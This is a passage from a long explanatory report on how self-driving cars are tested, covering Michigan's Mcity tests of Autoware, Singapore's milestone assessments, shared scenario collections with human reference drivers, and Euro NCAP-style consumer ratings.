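The car goes through each case three times, because the same software may not respond the same way every time. A collision in any run fails the case, the skill it belongs to, and the whole test. In the published trial, the 14 skills came to 783 cases, or 2,349 runs. A car that crashed in one run out of a thousand on average would have less than a 10 percent chance of passing, so a pass would be strong evidence of the car's ability in those 14 skills.

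The researchers also sort each run into one of five categories, from aggressive to ultra-conservative, to distinguish between cars that pass the test, much as Peng wanted to do with star ratings. Braking very late frightens pedestrians, and braking much too hard risks a rear-end crash.

An examiner can't try every possible cut-in, so Liu and colleagues assume that a car that avoids a collision in one case would probably also avoid one in similar cases. They space the tests more closely where the danger is greater, then calculate a confidence level for the skill, aiming for 95 percent in the trial. That level depends on the assumption, and for cut-ins they put the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case at zero. But software can fail in one case and pass very similar ones, and in the trial they found a fault that appeared only when two vehicles were in one particular position.

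### Making rare dangers common

A list of skills can include only the situations that somebody thought of. In the Driving Intelligence Test, the car instead drives whole laps of a simulated Mcity among simulated drivers, and the examiner estimates its crash rate per mile.

The simulated drivers behave like people in recorded traffic, including making mistakes. At each moment, each driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which leads to dangerous cut-ins and red-light running. The researchers adjusted how often each kind of mistake happens until the mix of crashes resembled the mix in real traffic. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

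Crashes are as rare in this traffic as on real roads, so the researchers make dangerous moments more frequent and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. At each moment, the program considers what every nearby vehicle might do next. It multiplies how likely each move is in real traffic by how likely that move is to cause a crash, then adds up the results for each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, and the program makes its dangerous moves more likely. The others keep driving naturally.

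The estimate of the crash rate is

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) × P(crash | xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x)/q(x).

Here n is the number of test runs and xᵢ is everything the surrounding traffic did in run i. P(crash | xᵢ) is 1 if the car crashed in that run and 0 if it didn't. P(x) is the probability that natural traffic would behave that way, and q(x) is the probability that the test's traffic would. The weight W therefore makes each crash count for less in proportion to how much more likely the program made that crash.

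Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 miles of natural traffic, but the program stages one every 10 miles. Each crash from a cut-in then counts as (1/10,000)/(1/10), or 1/1,000, of a crash. If the car has 20 such crashes in 1,000 test miles, they count as 20/1,000 = 0.02 crashes, a rate of one per 50,000 miles of natural traffic.

Counting the cut-ins gives the same answer. The car met 100 of them in the test and crashed in 20, or one in five. On a natural road it would meet one every 10,000 miles and crash in one of five, or once every 50,000 miles. Without this method, the examiner would have had to simulate about a million miles to see 20 crashes.

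The method gives the right answer on average, but a few heavily weighted crashes can still dominate the estimate in a short test. Suppose the car has one more crash in those 1,000 miles, in traffic that the program had not altered. This crash counts as about 1, fifty times as much as the other 20 together, and the estimate jumps to roughly one crash per 1,000 miles.

This matters most for mistakes that people would not make. The program predicts which moments are dangerous by using a model of a human driver in place of the tested car. If the tested car is likely to crash where a person would not, the program won't make that situation more common. Those crashes still enter the estimate at nearly full weight, but the examiner needs many more laps to find them. The researchers include a setting that limits the damage from wrong predictions, but it can't identify the situations where an unfamiliar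 system is weak.

### The trial on Autoware

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, free Level 4 driving software that many researchers use. It is not a commercial robotaxi, and they acknowledged that it may not perform as well as Waymo's system. They tested it for city streets with a 30-mile-per-hour limit, in daylight and dry weather.

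Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), also reported 6 passes, though not the same ones.

| Skill | Cases in 2026 | Runs with a collision in 2026 | Result in 2026 | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass | Fail |
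| Follow the car ahead | 40 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Respond to a car drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming car drifting over | 51 | 71% | Fail | Fail |
| Respond to a left-turning car | 99 | 56% | Fail | Fail |
| Turn left across traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail | Pass |
| Respond to a right-turning car | 72 | 3% | Fail | Fail |
| Turn right | 37 | 32% | Fail | Fail |
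| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Join a roundabout | 40 | 7% | Fail | Pass |
| Respond to a car joining a roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail | Fail |
| Pass a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Obey a traffic light | 40 | 0% | Pass | Pass |

The collision percentages are more informative than the pass-or-fail results, which count Autoware's left turns and its encounters with pedestrians away from crosswalks equally as failures, although it hit something in 3 percent of the former and 79 percent of the latter. Weak braking contributed to the collisions. In one low-risk case from 2025, a pedestrian was 14.7 meters ahead, and Autoware began to brake only when it was very close. It never braked harder than 2.5 meters per second squared, about a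 quarter of g, and hit the pedestrian.

Autoware was mostly overcautious in the tests it passed. It overreacted to 81 percent of cut-ins, and in 71 percent of crosswalk cases it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone.

Four of the 14 results changed between the two papers. The number of cases also changed for three of those four skills, and both papers describe the software as "the latest version" of Autoware, so readers can't tell how much of the difference came from the software and how much from the test. This would be a serious problem for a public yardstick, because nobody could compare a car that took the 2025 test with one that took the 2026 test.

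In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps over 936 hours of computing. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles. The simulation also counts light touches that people might never report, but those could not explain such a large gap. The 2025 paper reports the same crash rate, laps and hours, so this result apparently comes from the earlier trial.

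The laps also revealed faults that the researchers were not looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout in one particular position, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. The researchers reported this to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. At another roundabout, Autoware had the right of way and did not yield until an aggressive driver was already in its path, and it crashed. It also stopped at a green light for a car on the cross street, because its predictions did not account for the other car's red light. The manual already mentioned that limitation.

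However, Autoware was an easy subject for importance sampling. A car that crashes about once every 330 miles would crash about 30 times in 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic, so the examiner hardly needs to speed up the test. The method would be much more valuable for a car that crashes once in a million miles, but the Autoware trial provides little evidence of how well it would work there. Liu and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that the estimates are unbiased, but an unbiased estimate can still need a great many laps to be precise.

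### Which commercial cars have taken it

The Michigan researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 with FSD version 12.5.5 on Mcity's real streets. They used a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a vehicle can drive over without damage. They attached only a precise GPS receiver to the Tesla and sent the car no information. The Tesla faced the dummy car turning left across its path in five cases and the dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk in another five, and it avoided a collision in all ten.

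Autoware did very badly at the same two skills, but the results are not directly comparable. Autoware was tested on 132 cases in simulation, and the Tesla on ten on a track at about 20 miles per hour. A car that fails a quarter of such cases would have about a 6 percent chance of passing all ten. The researchers presented the Tesla runs as a demonstration that the method works on a real car, not as a full assessment.

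At least one developer, May Mobility, has submitted its vehicles. It brought a shuttle to Mcity in November 2023, before starting a service in Detroit for older people and people with disabilities. The University of Michigan's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023) described both parts of the test and reported that the work was expected to run through February. May Mobility's chief executive, Edwin Olson, later said that the vehicles had gone through the program and then a month of tests at a second track, according to Roman's *Inside May Mobility's Detroit AV Deployment* (2024), which gave no scores. The City of Detroit's *As Accessibili-D AV mobility shuttle nears end of successful 1-year trial* called the pilot "highly successful" and gave ridership figures.

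May Mobility began as a University of Michigan startup, and the university disclosed that it has a financial interest in the company. This doesn't mean the examiners were lenient, but outsiders can't check without a published score, and a rival might reasonably prefer a different examiner.

Other companies have taken part with less publicity. Liu and McGuire wrote in The Hill that they had put "a range of commercial autonomous vehicle systems" through the license-style test and found several weaknesses that required software changes. They did not identify the systems or the weaknesses. The tests may well have made some cars safer, but passengers did not learn which ones.

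### Tests that governments run

Singapore requires every self-driving vehicle to pass an assessment before it goes on the road. The country's transport regulator, the Land Transport Authority, developed the tests with a Nanyang Technological University center that has a two-hectare track with local road layouts and traffic rules. According to the authority's *Autonomous Vehicles*, the Milestone 1 test covers basic maneuvers on the closed track. The Straits Times reported that this test includes emergency stops and reactions to stationary and moving obstacles. The Milestone 2 test adds advanced maneuvers, simulation, a review of documents and a drive on public roads.

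These tests are only part of the process. A developer can apply for driverless service if several of its vehicles have done similar work elsewhere for at least a year. It must then pass Milestone 1, demonstrate the vehicle on the intended route and show that its remote staff can do their job. Finally, the authority assesses data from drives on the approved route with an operator still on board. Developers of less mature systems must pass Milestone 1, and also Milestone 2 if they plan to drive in heavy traffic or at complicated junctions.

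Singapore has published some results. In February 2023 a minister told parliament that 43 vehicles had passed Milestone 1 and one had passed Milestone 2, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Oral Reply by Senior Minister of State for Finance and Transport* (2023). A single developer may have entered several of these vehicles, and the counts leave out failed attempts and how well each vehicle drove. Companies announce their own passes. Fortune (2025) reported that the transport operator ComfortDelGro did so for its first self-driving shuttles.

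ComfortDelGro's shuttles also show that a first test can miss problems. The shuttles had to pass the track test before driving in Punggol district, but one of them had an accident there in January 2026. In the Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Managing Teething Issues of Autonomous Vehicle Shuttle Implementation in Punggol* (2026), the acting minister said the accident highlighted the importance of a period in which the vehicles adapt to local conditions and safety officers get used to them. The authority and the company reviewed how staff switch between automated and manual driving, which a test of the software alone would not cover. By July, the figures in the Land Transport Authority's *Service Enhancements to Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol* (2026) were about passengers. More than 11,500 people had used the Punggol shuttles, and 99 percent of about 900 survey respondents had felt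 safe.

China also makes developers pass tests on a closed course before they get a permit to test on public roads. Like a Milestone 1 pass, the permit shows only that a car met the minimum. Liu told Krisher that Europe and China already put self-driving cars through basic third-party tests.

### Preparing for the exam

If developers know what is in a test, they will train their software for it. The Grab and WeRide shuttles in Singapore had a month and a half of training and preparation before they passed Milestone 1. Some of this training is harmless because it teaches the car something useful, such as how to handle every avoidable cut-in. It becomes a problem when the software learns only the exact test cases, or when the company neglects whatever the examiner leaves out.

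Peng's reply was to keep the exact cases secret and choose them at random. Liu and colleagues likewise vary the traffic on every lap of the Driving Intelligence Test, which they say reduces the risk that a developer will game it. Random traffic does stop a developer from memorizing specific traffic situations, but their simulator, TeraSim, is open source, so a developer could still train its software extensively on the same simulated drivers. The software might then become very good at anticipating those drivers and only somewhat better with real ones. An examiner could reduce this risk by keeping a private version of TeraSim with different drivers and streets.

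Neither method helps with situations that are missing from the test. The 14 skills correspond to types of crash that made up 63.3 percent of those reported in Mcity's home county in 2021, but they don't include construction zones, which twice led Waymo to stop driving on freeways in 2026. They also leave out emergency vehicles, school buses and police officers directing traffic. Only one of the 14 checks obedience to a traffic rule, the red light, and the researchers agree that a full test would need more. They also left traffic disruption out of their study. Their reply is that an examiner can add skills to the list, and that the laps in simulated traffic are there to catch what the list misses. However, a simulator without construction workers can't reveal how a car treats them. (The next step, agreeing on a shared list of situations and on how good a driver has to be in each, is a project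 of its own.)

### Whether simulated traffic is realistic enough

Liu and colleagues consider the gap between simulation and reality one of their biggest difficulties. They attribute it to differences in what the car's sensors receive and in how the simulated people behave.

In the Autoware trial, the researchers avoided the sensor problem by giving the software the exact position of every other road user. The results therefore measure Autoware's decisions but not its ability to detect other road users. A system that often failed to notice pedestrians at dusk could have got the same score. The researchers suggest adding realistic simulated camera and sensor data, which would matter even more for newer systems in which one neural network turns camera images directly into driving commands.

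Their main evidence that the other drivers behave realistically is that the simulated crash rate and mix of crashes match Michigan's. This is encouraging, but they had adjusted the drivers' mistakes to produce that match, so it is not an independent check. They had no real measurements to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights. They also say imitating people accurately over long periods remains hard.

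Tests on the track help a little. The researchers drove a real Lincoln with Autoware around Mcity while a computer surrounded it with virtual vehicles. It crashed in several ways, as in the simulation. In one crash, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. But the virtual vehicles came from the same simulator, and the researchers again gave Autoware their exact positions, so the track tests mainly confirmed that a real car responds to the software's commands roughly as a simulated one does.

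A stronger check of the simulator would be to test a system with a well-documented crash record. If the simulated crash rate for Waymo's software were about the same as its cars' actual rate on comparable streets, people would have good reason to trust the simulator's results for a new system. An error that affected every system equally would matter less for a ranking, because it would raise or lower all the rates together. But the error might also favor one developer, for example if the simulated drivers resembled those that developer had used to train its software.

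### Getting hold of the car

The Michigan tests treat the car as a black box: the examiner watches what it does and never looks inside the software. Liu and colleagues consider this fairer because the same procedure works for any design. Liu and McGuire add that companies would keep their proprietary data. This deals with the fear of losing trade secrets, but the examiner still needs a car to test.

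Anyone can buy a Tesla and take it to a test track, but an outside examiner needs Waymo's cooperation to test its robotaxis, because Waymo doesn't sell them and a passenger can't send one to Mcity for a test with a child dummy. The Driving Intelligence Test needs even more cooperation, because the developer has to let its software run in the simulator or accept virtual vehicles on the track, and would have to do so again after important updates.

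A developer that expects a poor result can decline the test, or take it privately and not disclose the score. In 2024, Liu proposed making a basic test compulsory. The federal government is now considering tests of this kind, but a city or state could also make one a condition of a contract or permit and require the company to publish the score. Detroit made the Mcity tests part of its preparations for the May Mobility service, for which it was paying $2.4 million. Singapore has a simpler way to compel developers, which is to bar any company that refuses the test from its roads.

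## Shared scenario collections and pass marks

The Michigan test reflects one university's choice of skills and dangers. Many engineers would prefer a collection of test cases that the whole industry builds and uses, with an agreed standard for passing, so that developers could compare results. Companies, universities and governments have all tried to set up something like this. One collection now holds more than 250,000 scenarios, but the public still can't look up how any robotaxi did on them.

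### Turning one situation into thousands of cases

A scenario begins as a short description, such as a slower car moving into the lane just ahead of the test car. A simulator also needs numbers, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, a United Nations rule for cars that drive themselves in their lane on highways, lists the important ones. For a cut-in like this one, they include both cars' speeds, the gap between them and how fast the other car moves sideways. Others describe the lanes, slope, road surface, light and weather.

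Engineers use the term "logical scenario" for a description that gives a range for each number. Picking one value from every range gives a single test case. Ten values each for the two speeds, the gap and the sideways speed make 10,000 cases. Ten values each for road curvature, grip and light raise the total to 10 million, all for one kind of maneuver. At a minute per case, one computer would need 19 years to run them.

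Engineers therefore try to describe each scenario with as few numbers as possible, but leaving one out can change the result. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) simulated four driver models in maneuvers recorded on German motorways and in simplified versions of them, and checked how often the result changed between pass and fail. The simplifications that the UN regulation uses made a significant difference, and some alternatives matched the recordings better.

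Developers also need to load the same case into different simulators. ASAM, a standards organization, publishes common formats for traffic movements (OpenSCENARIO) and roads (OpenDRIVE). Sharing a file does not guarantee a fair comparison, though, because simulators model brakes, tires and sensors differently. According to an article from ASAM (2021), results from different suppliers' tools are not necessarily comparable.

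### How much a collection covers

Recorded traffic is the obvious source of scenarios, but most of it is uneventful. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) drew on drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. Filtering these for reasonably critical situations that fit the UN regulation left 136 cut-ins and 38 cases of a car braking ahead. The hardest braking was 3.3 meters per second squared, while the regulation specifies 6.

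De Gelder and Op den Camp had the same difficulty with the same recordings, which contained no collisions or near-collisions. To cover more dangerous cases, they started each one ten times, with the test car following between 2 and 0.2 seconds behind. But the recordings can't show how often people cut in at the shortest of these gaps.

Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe Waymo's scenario library in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. The library draws on human crashes and near-crashes, the company's own test driving, and experts' knowledge of the area where the cars will operate. They say that it "converges to a representative set" as engineers add to it. They do not weight the scenarios by how common each one is, so the results, unlike those from the Michigan laps, can't be turned into a crash rate.

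An outsider could check a claim of convergence by comparing new events with the collection. If 1,000 emergencies in a row all fit scenarios already in the collection, up to 0.3 percent of emergencies could still be of a kind it lacks, by the same arithmetic as for a clean crash record. If a fleet has one emergency every 1,000 miles, that upper limit means one unlisted emergency every 333,000 miles. Waymo drives 3.9 million miles a week, so at that rate it would have about a dozen unlisted emergencies a week.

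Even this check can overstate a collection's coverage, because an event can fit a category without resembling any case the engineers tested. For example, a collection might have hundreds of cut-ins by cars and none by motorcycles.

### A competent and careful driver

Somebody then has to decide how well a car must do to pass. According to Kusano and colleagues, the international standard ISO 34502 offers two approaches. One sets a maximum rate of dangerous behavior, such as once in a given number of hours. The other uses a model of a good human driver and requires the car to avoid any collision that this driver would avoid. A maximum rate makes it easy to compare totals, but a car could fail badly in one kind of situation and make up for it elsewhere. With the driver model, testers judge each case separately.

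The UN regulation takes the second approach. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the treaty record of the United Nations (2020). Its reference driver is "competent and careful". When another car cuts in, this driver becomes alert once that car's center is more than 0.375 meters from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, a total delay of 1.15 seconds. Deceleration then rises to 0.774 g (7.59 m/s²) over 0.6 seconds.

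Suppose the test car is closing on the other car at 10 meters per second, about 22 miles per hour. It covers 11.5 meters of the gap before the driver brakes. To avoid a collision, it has to lose the whole 10 meters per second in the distance that remains, d, which takes braking of

a = v²/(2d) = 10²/(2d).

| Gap when the driver becomes alert | Distance left after 1.15 seconds | Braking needed | Result if the brakes work at full force at once | Result with the regulation's 0.6-second build-up |
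|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 3.5 m | 14.3 m/s² | Collision | Collision |
| 20 m | 8.5 m | 5.9 m/s² | Avoided | Collision |
| 25 m | 13.5 m | 3.7 m/s² | Avoided | Avoided |

If the brakes reached full force instantly, the driver would need a gap of 18.1 meters. Because the force takes time to build up, the driver needs 21.0 meters, so the 20-meter cut-in ends in a collision at about 9 miles per hour. The regulation allows slightly harder braking, 0.85 g, once the two cars fully overlap, but the driver would still need 20.4 meters. An automated car that crashed in this case would fail under the calculation that assumes instant full braking, but could be excused under the regulation's own numbers.

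The table is also based on the other car holding its speed, as it does in the regulation's version of a cut-in. If that car slowed gently, at 2 m/s², the driver would need more than 26 meters even with instant braking, so the 25-meter cut-in would become unavoidable too. One of de Gelder and Op den Camp's alternative descriptions adds this slowing to the scenario.

A standard based on a human driver can be too easy for a computer. Software that reacted in 0.35 seconds would have 11.5 meters left in the 15-meter case and could avoid the collision by braking at about 4.3 m/s². The regulation states that an automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that count as unpreventable for a person, but the reference-driver standard does not require it to.

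### Testing the reference drivers

The regulation offers two reference drivers as guidance. The second has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross. It brakes gently if the risk is low and harder if it is high, up to 6 m/s². If both drivers began reacting at the same moment, the second would need about 18 meters in the example above, compared with 21 for the first. Only the second would therefore be able to prevent a collision in the 20-meter cut-in.

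Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both reference drivers with real people. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had put cameras and radar in volunteers' cars. In each, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers removed the volunteer's braking from the reconstruction and let each reference driver respond instead.

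The first driver braked in 34 of the 38 events, and in 27 of them it braked later than the volunteer, typically by half a second. It crashed in three of the 24 events that would have ended in a crash if nobody had braked. The crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly, because this driver always takes the same time to react, however urgent the situation. The second driver did not crash, but it braked earlier than the volunteer in 28 of the 38 events and once braked for a car two lanes away.

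Near-crashes are a slightly unfair sample, since people avoided a collision in all of them. The effect is probably small, because only three of the initial 685 events were crashes. The researchers also think the volunteers, two-thirds of whom were under 35, were closer to average drivers than to careful ones. If so, a careful driver would have braked earlier than the volunteers did, and the first model looks even worse.

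A regulator that relied on the first driver might pass a car that crashes where ordinary people don't. If the second driver brakes whenever a car in the next lane wobbles slightly, it may avoid a sudden cut-in that no careful person could have avoided, and an automated car would then fail for being no better than a good human. Olleja and colleagues want regulators to check reference drivers against real crashes and near-crashes before using them.

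A passenger would learn little from the result. A car that meets the regulation gets an approval mark with a country code and a number, which shows that the car passed but not by how much.

### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo's reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), models an unimpaired person who keeps their eyes on the road. Kusano and colleagues say that no such person exists, since everyone sometimes glances at the controls or reaches for something. Unlike the two UN drivers, NIEON can swerve as well as brake. The simulation runs braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever turns out best, although a real driver would have to choose without knowing the outcomes.

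Waymo tested NIEON on reconstructions of real fatal crashes, putting it in the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON prevented 84 percent of the serious injury risk. This figure is for the benchmark, not Waymo's cars, but it shows that the benchmark is demanding.

Waymo's software has to do at least about as well as NIEON in each group of scenarios, but not in every single scenario, which Waymo considers impractical. Waymo groups the scenarios by type of conflict and by who else is involved, such as a cyclist or another car. It used this method, along with others, to prepare for offering driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix. It aims to finish the tests, which are mostly done in simulation, within several weeks of choosing a new software version. Unlike crash counts, a shared suite could therefore probably keep up with new releases.

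However, Waymo picked the scenarios, built the reference driver, formed the groups, ran the simulations and judged the outcome. Parts of NIEON depend on expert judgment, and an average over a group can hide a case the software handles badly. The tests cover only emergencies that another road user starts. They leave out sensor failures, and they would not have caught Waymo's cars driving into a closed construction zone. The method is a good model for an outside examiner, but Waymo's own use of it can't show whether its cars are better than Tesla's.

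### What became of the shared collections

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Voyage, a startup that tested self-driving cars in retirement communities, responded by publishing its safety procedures for anyone to use. According to The Drive's *Startup Voyage Wants to Open Source Self-Driving Car Safety*, the first release included a list of the scenarios Voyage tested and code for making hardware and software fail on command. In *Open Autonomous Safety*, Voyage invited contributions and said it wanted the project to become an industry standard. But Ecosyste.ms' *open-autonomous-safety*, a record of the project's files, shows that they were created on April 13, 2018, and last changed on June 4, less than eight weeks later.

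Germany's PEGASUS project had funding from the government and backing from large companies. Bosch's *PEGASUS-Schlussbericht* explains that it aimed to create generally accepted quality criteria, tools and scenarios for Level 3 driving on highways. Its methods have outlasted the project. PEGASUS promoted the common file formats, and *PEGASUS Project Family Perspective* (Fischer, Köster and Mosebach, 2023) describes two successor projects, one on simulation and one on how to argue that a vehicle is safe.

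Europe lacked a common scenario collection even after PEGASUS. The University of Warwick's *Projects and initiatives* still describes scenario databases as fragmented and unable to work together. A newer project, SYNERGIES, has a budget of €18.6 million, mostly from the European Union, to tackle this. Its partners include BMW, Renault, Stellantis and Toyota's European arm.

The nearest thing to a shared scenario collection is Safety Pool, which the University of Warwick built with the company Deepen AI. The World Economic Forum and the British government supported it, according to Safety Pool's *Introduction* (2021). Innovation News Network's *World's largest scenario database for automated vehicles opens to public* reported that more than 450 organizations had enrolled by the time it opened to the public. Early members included the chipmaker Nvidia, the parts supplier Denso, Motional and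 Canada's transport ministry. The university also arranged with a subsidiary of CATARC, a Chinese automotive research company, to add Chinese scenarios.

Safety Pool is still active in 2026. The University of Warwick's *Test Scenario* calls it the world's largest public scenario database for automated driving and says that organizations use it to exchange scenarios, run tests and inform policy. Members share scenarios but not their test results, so a developer can run its software on thousands of them without disclosing how it performed.

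The American AV TEST initiative collected information about road tests rather than testing vehicles itself. Participants supplied the locations and dates of their road tests, descriptions of their vehicles and links to state laws, which NHTSA put on an online map. NHTSA began the initiative as a pilot with nine states and nine companies, and by January 2021 it had 52 participants, according to NHTSA's *U.S. Department of Transportation Announces Expansion of AV TEST Initiative*. VentureBeat's *U.S. NHTSA opens AV TEST autonomous vehicle tracking program to all stakeholders* (2021) reported that Tesla, Baidu, Pony.ai and Amazon had declined to provide data.

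A truck drivers' association asked NHTSA to make reporting mandatory and to collect data on how well the vehicles perform. NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) that both requests were "outside of the scope of the project". It also acknowledged that entries could become outdated, since a company might never report that it had stopped testing. The last federal approval for collecting the data ran until June 30, 2026, and NHTSA's long summary of its automated vehicle work a month later doesn't mention the program.

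| Attempt | What it shares | Status in 2026 | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Autonomous Safety | One startup's scenarios, procedures and test code | No recorded change since June 2018 | The files, but no test results |
| PEGASUS | Methods and scenarios for highway driving | Finished, with successors | Reports and file formats |
| Safety Pool | More than 250,000 scenarios | Active | No developer's scores |
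| AV TEST | Test locations and state laws | Approval to collect data ended in June unless renewed | A map, without safety data |

NHTSA has since started again, proposing a voluntary review program called AV STEP in January 2025, but it withdrew the proposal in 2026, citing progress on other projects. In a March report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) said it was still researching objective ways to choose test scenarios. That summer, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND to gather data for the first federal performance standards. The agency hopes to have its final rule in January 2029, but the consortium will finish after that if it takes the full three years.

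### Why developers keep their scenarios

A good scenario library takes years of driving to build, and it shows a rival where a company's cars have had trouble. Most leading developers, "most famously Waymo", treat their libraries as proprietary, according to Deepen AI's *Safety Pool Announces 100,000 Self-Driving Test Scenarios Ready For Download*, an article by an investor in the company. RAND had already asked companies to share more data in 2018, in a proposal for common safety measures written at Uber's request. Hawkins, in *Self-driving cars need a common language to talk about safety*, predicted that companies would not respond, for fear of exposing trade secrets.

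Safety Pool tries to solve this with credits. As Autonomous Vehicle International explains, members earn credits by submitting scenarios and spend them on access to other scenarios. The system scores each submission on how unusual and valid it is, so a company can't earn much by uploading hundreds of near-identical cut-ins. This suits a newcomer with a small library better than a company like Waymo, which has the most scenarios to give away and would gain the least from access to the rest.

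European researchers have also worked on a tool that would search many databases at once while letting owners keep their collections. This would make scenarios easier to find, but owners could still withhold the best ones. A regulator could require a company to submit a scenario after every serious incident, with the details of its software removed. The company would lose some of its competitive advantage, but the public is already put at risk when a second developer has to discover the same danger for itself.

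### Fairness to different designs

Scenario collections can favor one kind of car. Waymo prefers to test with sensor data, real or simulated, because noise in the data can affect how its software reacts in an emergency. But recordings from Waymo's sensors can't be used to test a Tesla, which has different sensors in different places. If the collection instead gives every car the exact positions of nearby objects, as the Michigan researchers did with Autoware, cars of any design can take the test, but it no longer checks how well they detect those objects.

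A compromise is to describe the scene once and have a simulator work out what each car's sensors would pick up. The examiner would then have to trust the model of each sensor and need to repeat some cases on a real track to check the models.

Scenarios also need to match where a car drives. Cut-ins on German motorways are a poor test for a robotaxi that drives among San Francisco's cyclists and double-parked vans. Safety Pool covers many operating conditions, so an examiner could choose only the scenarios that match a particular car's conditions. But two companies' scores would then be comparable only on the scenarios they shared.

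### Public cases and secret ones

If the test cases are public, developers will train on them. The University of Waterloo's *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios*, for example, offers free simulations of the 2026 crash-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating program, and any developer can run them as often as it likes.

American law makes it difficult for the examiner to keep the cases secret. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a federal standard needs objective test procedures that let a manufacturer check that its vehicle complies. A manufacturer can't do that without knowing what the test contains. Publishing the ranges and drawing the exact values at random, much as Peng suggested for Mcity, would probably fit the law better, because a manufacturer could prepare for the whole range.

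The rules for federal standards would not bind a city or a ratings organization, so either could use a secret test suite. Developers would have to trust the organization keeping the suite not to leak cases to a rival, and the public would have to trust it not to go easy on its funders. A university that takes research money from carmakers might struggle to convince both groups.

Secret cases also stop being secret once they are used on a track, because the car's sensors record everything that happens for its developer to see. The keeper could instead run the software on its own computers and release only a score, but then the developer would have to hand over its most valuable code, and engineers could not see what to fix. Otherwise the keeper would have to retire cases after use and find new ones, and the best source of those is the private libraries of the companies being tested.

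The keeper of a scenario collection cannot write a test case for a danger that nobody has thought of. Simulated traffic with random mistakes, like Michigan's, can reveal some of these dangers, and adding a case after every serious incident should keep the same danger from surprising developers twice. After three Waymo cars drove into the closed construction zone near Burlingame, for example, the keeper of an active public suite could have turned the scene into a test within weeks and run every other developer's software through it. The test would have come too late for Waymo, but regulators would have learned from it whether Tesla's or Zoox's cars were likely to make the same mistake.

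## Consumer ratings

Car buyers in Europe can compare new models by their results in the same crash tests. Euro NCAP, a rating program backed by governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers, runs the tests, scores the cars and awards up to five stars. Its ratings meet all four requirements for a public test, and some people want similar ratings for driving software. Several organizations already rate Level 2 driver assistance, but they mostly score how well a car supports and monitors its human driver, so their ratings are little use for judging a robotaxi.

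### How a car gets its stars

Euro NCAP publishes its test procedures in advance. Its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) allows a manufacturer, a member organization or a third party to nominate any model that is on sale or about to be, and whoever nominates it pays for the tests. Euro NCAP selects the test cars at random, and they must match the ones customers get and have the latest software. A laboratory runs the tests, and Euro NCAP then publishes the results with the software version.

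Manufacturers can't easily cheat or opt out. If a laboratory finds a prototype part in a car, Euro NCAP repeats the test and normally bills the maker. It also uses stricter methods to choose test cars for that maker's next two models, such as taking them from dealers' stock, and chooses them at least a month after the first deliveries. A maker that expects a bad result can't stop a member organization from nominating its car. If the maker withholds technical data, the car gets no score for the part of the assessment that needs that data.

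Carmakers strongly opposed Euro NCAP when it began crash-testing in 1997, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*. The early results exposed serious weaknesses in ordinary family cars. But makers were soon advertising their five-star results, so a competitor with two stars had a commercial reason to improve its car even if the law didn't require it. *Vision 2030*, Euro NCAP's 2022 roadmap, says the organization had promoted speed-limit assistance since 2009, long before European rules made a version of it compulsory.

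American carmakers seem to respond to ratings too. IIHS tests how well cars avoid hitting a car, motorcycle or truck trailer ahead. It tested 85 models from 2025, and more than 70 percent earned one of the top two grades. IIHS reported that the share had risen to more than 77 percent among the 2026 models tested so far. Part of the increase could come from which models it tested first.

As cars improve, a rating stops distinguishing between them unless the tests get harder. Euro NCAP now updates its tests every three years, and Euro NCAP (2025) described the 2026 changes as the largest since 2009. Even so, three of the four cars in its September 2026 results earned five stars, and the fourth did so with an optional safety pack (Euro NCAP, 2026). A buyer choosing among those four would have to compare the detailed scores.

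### A proposal for rating driving software

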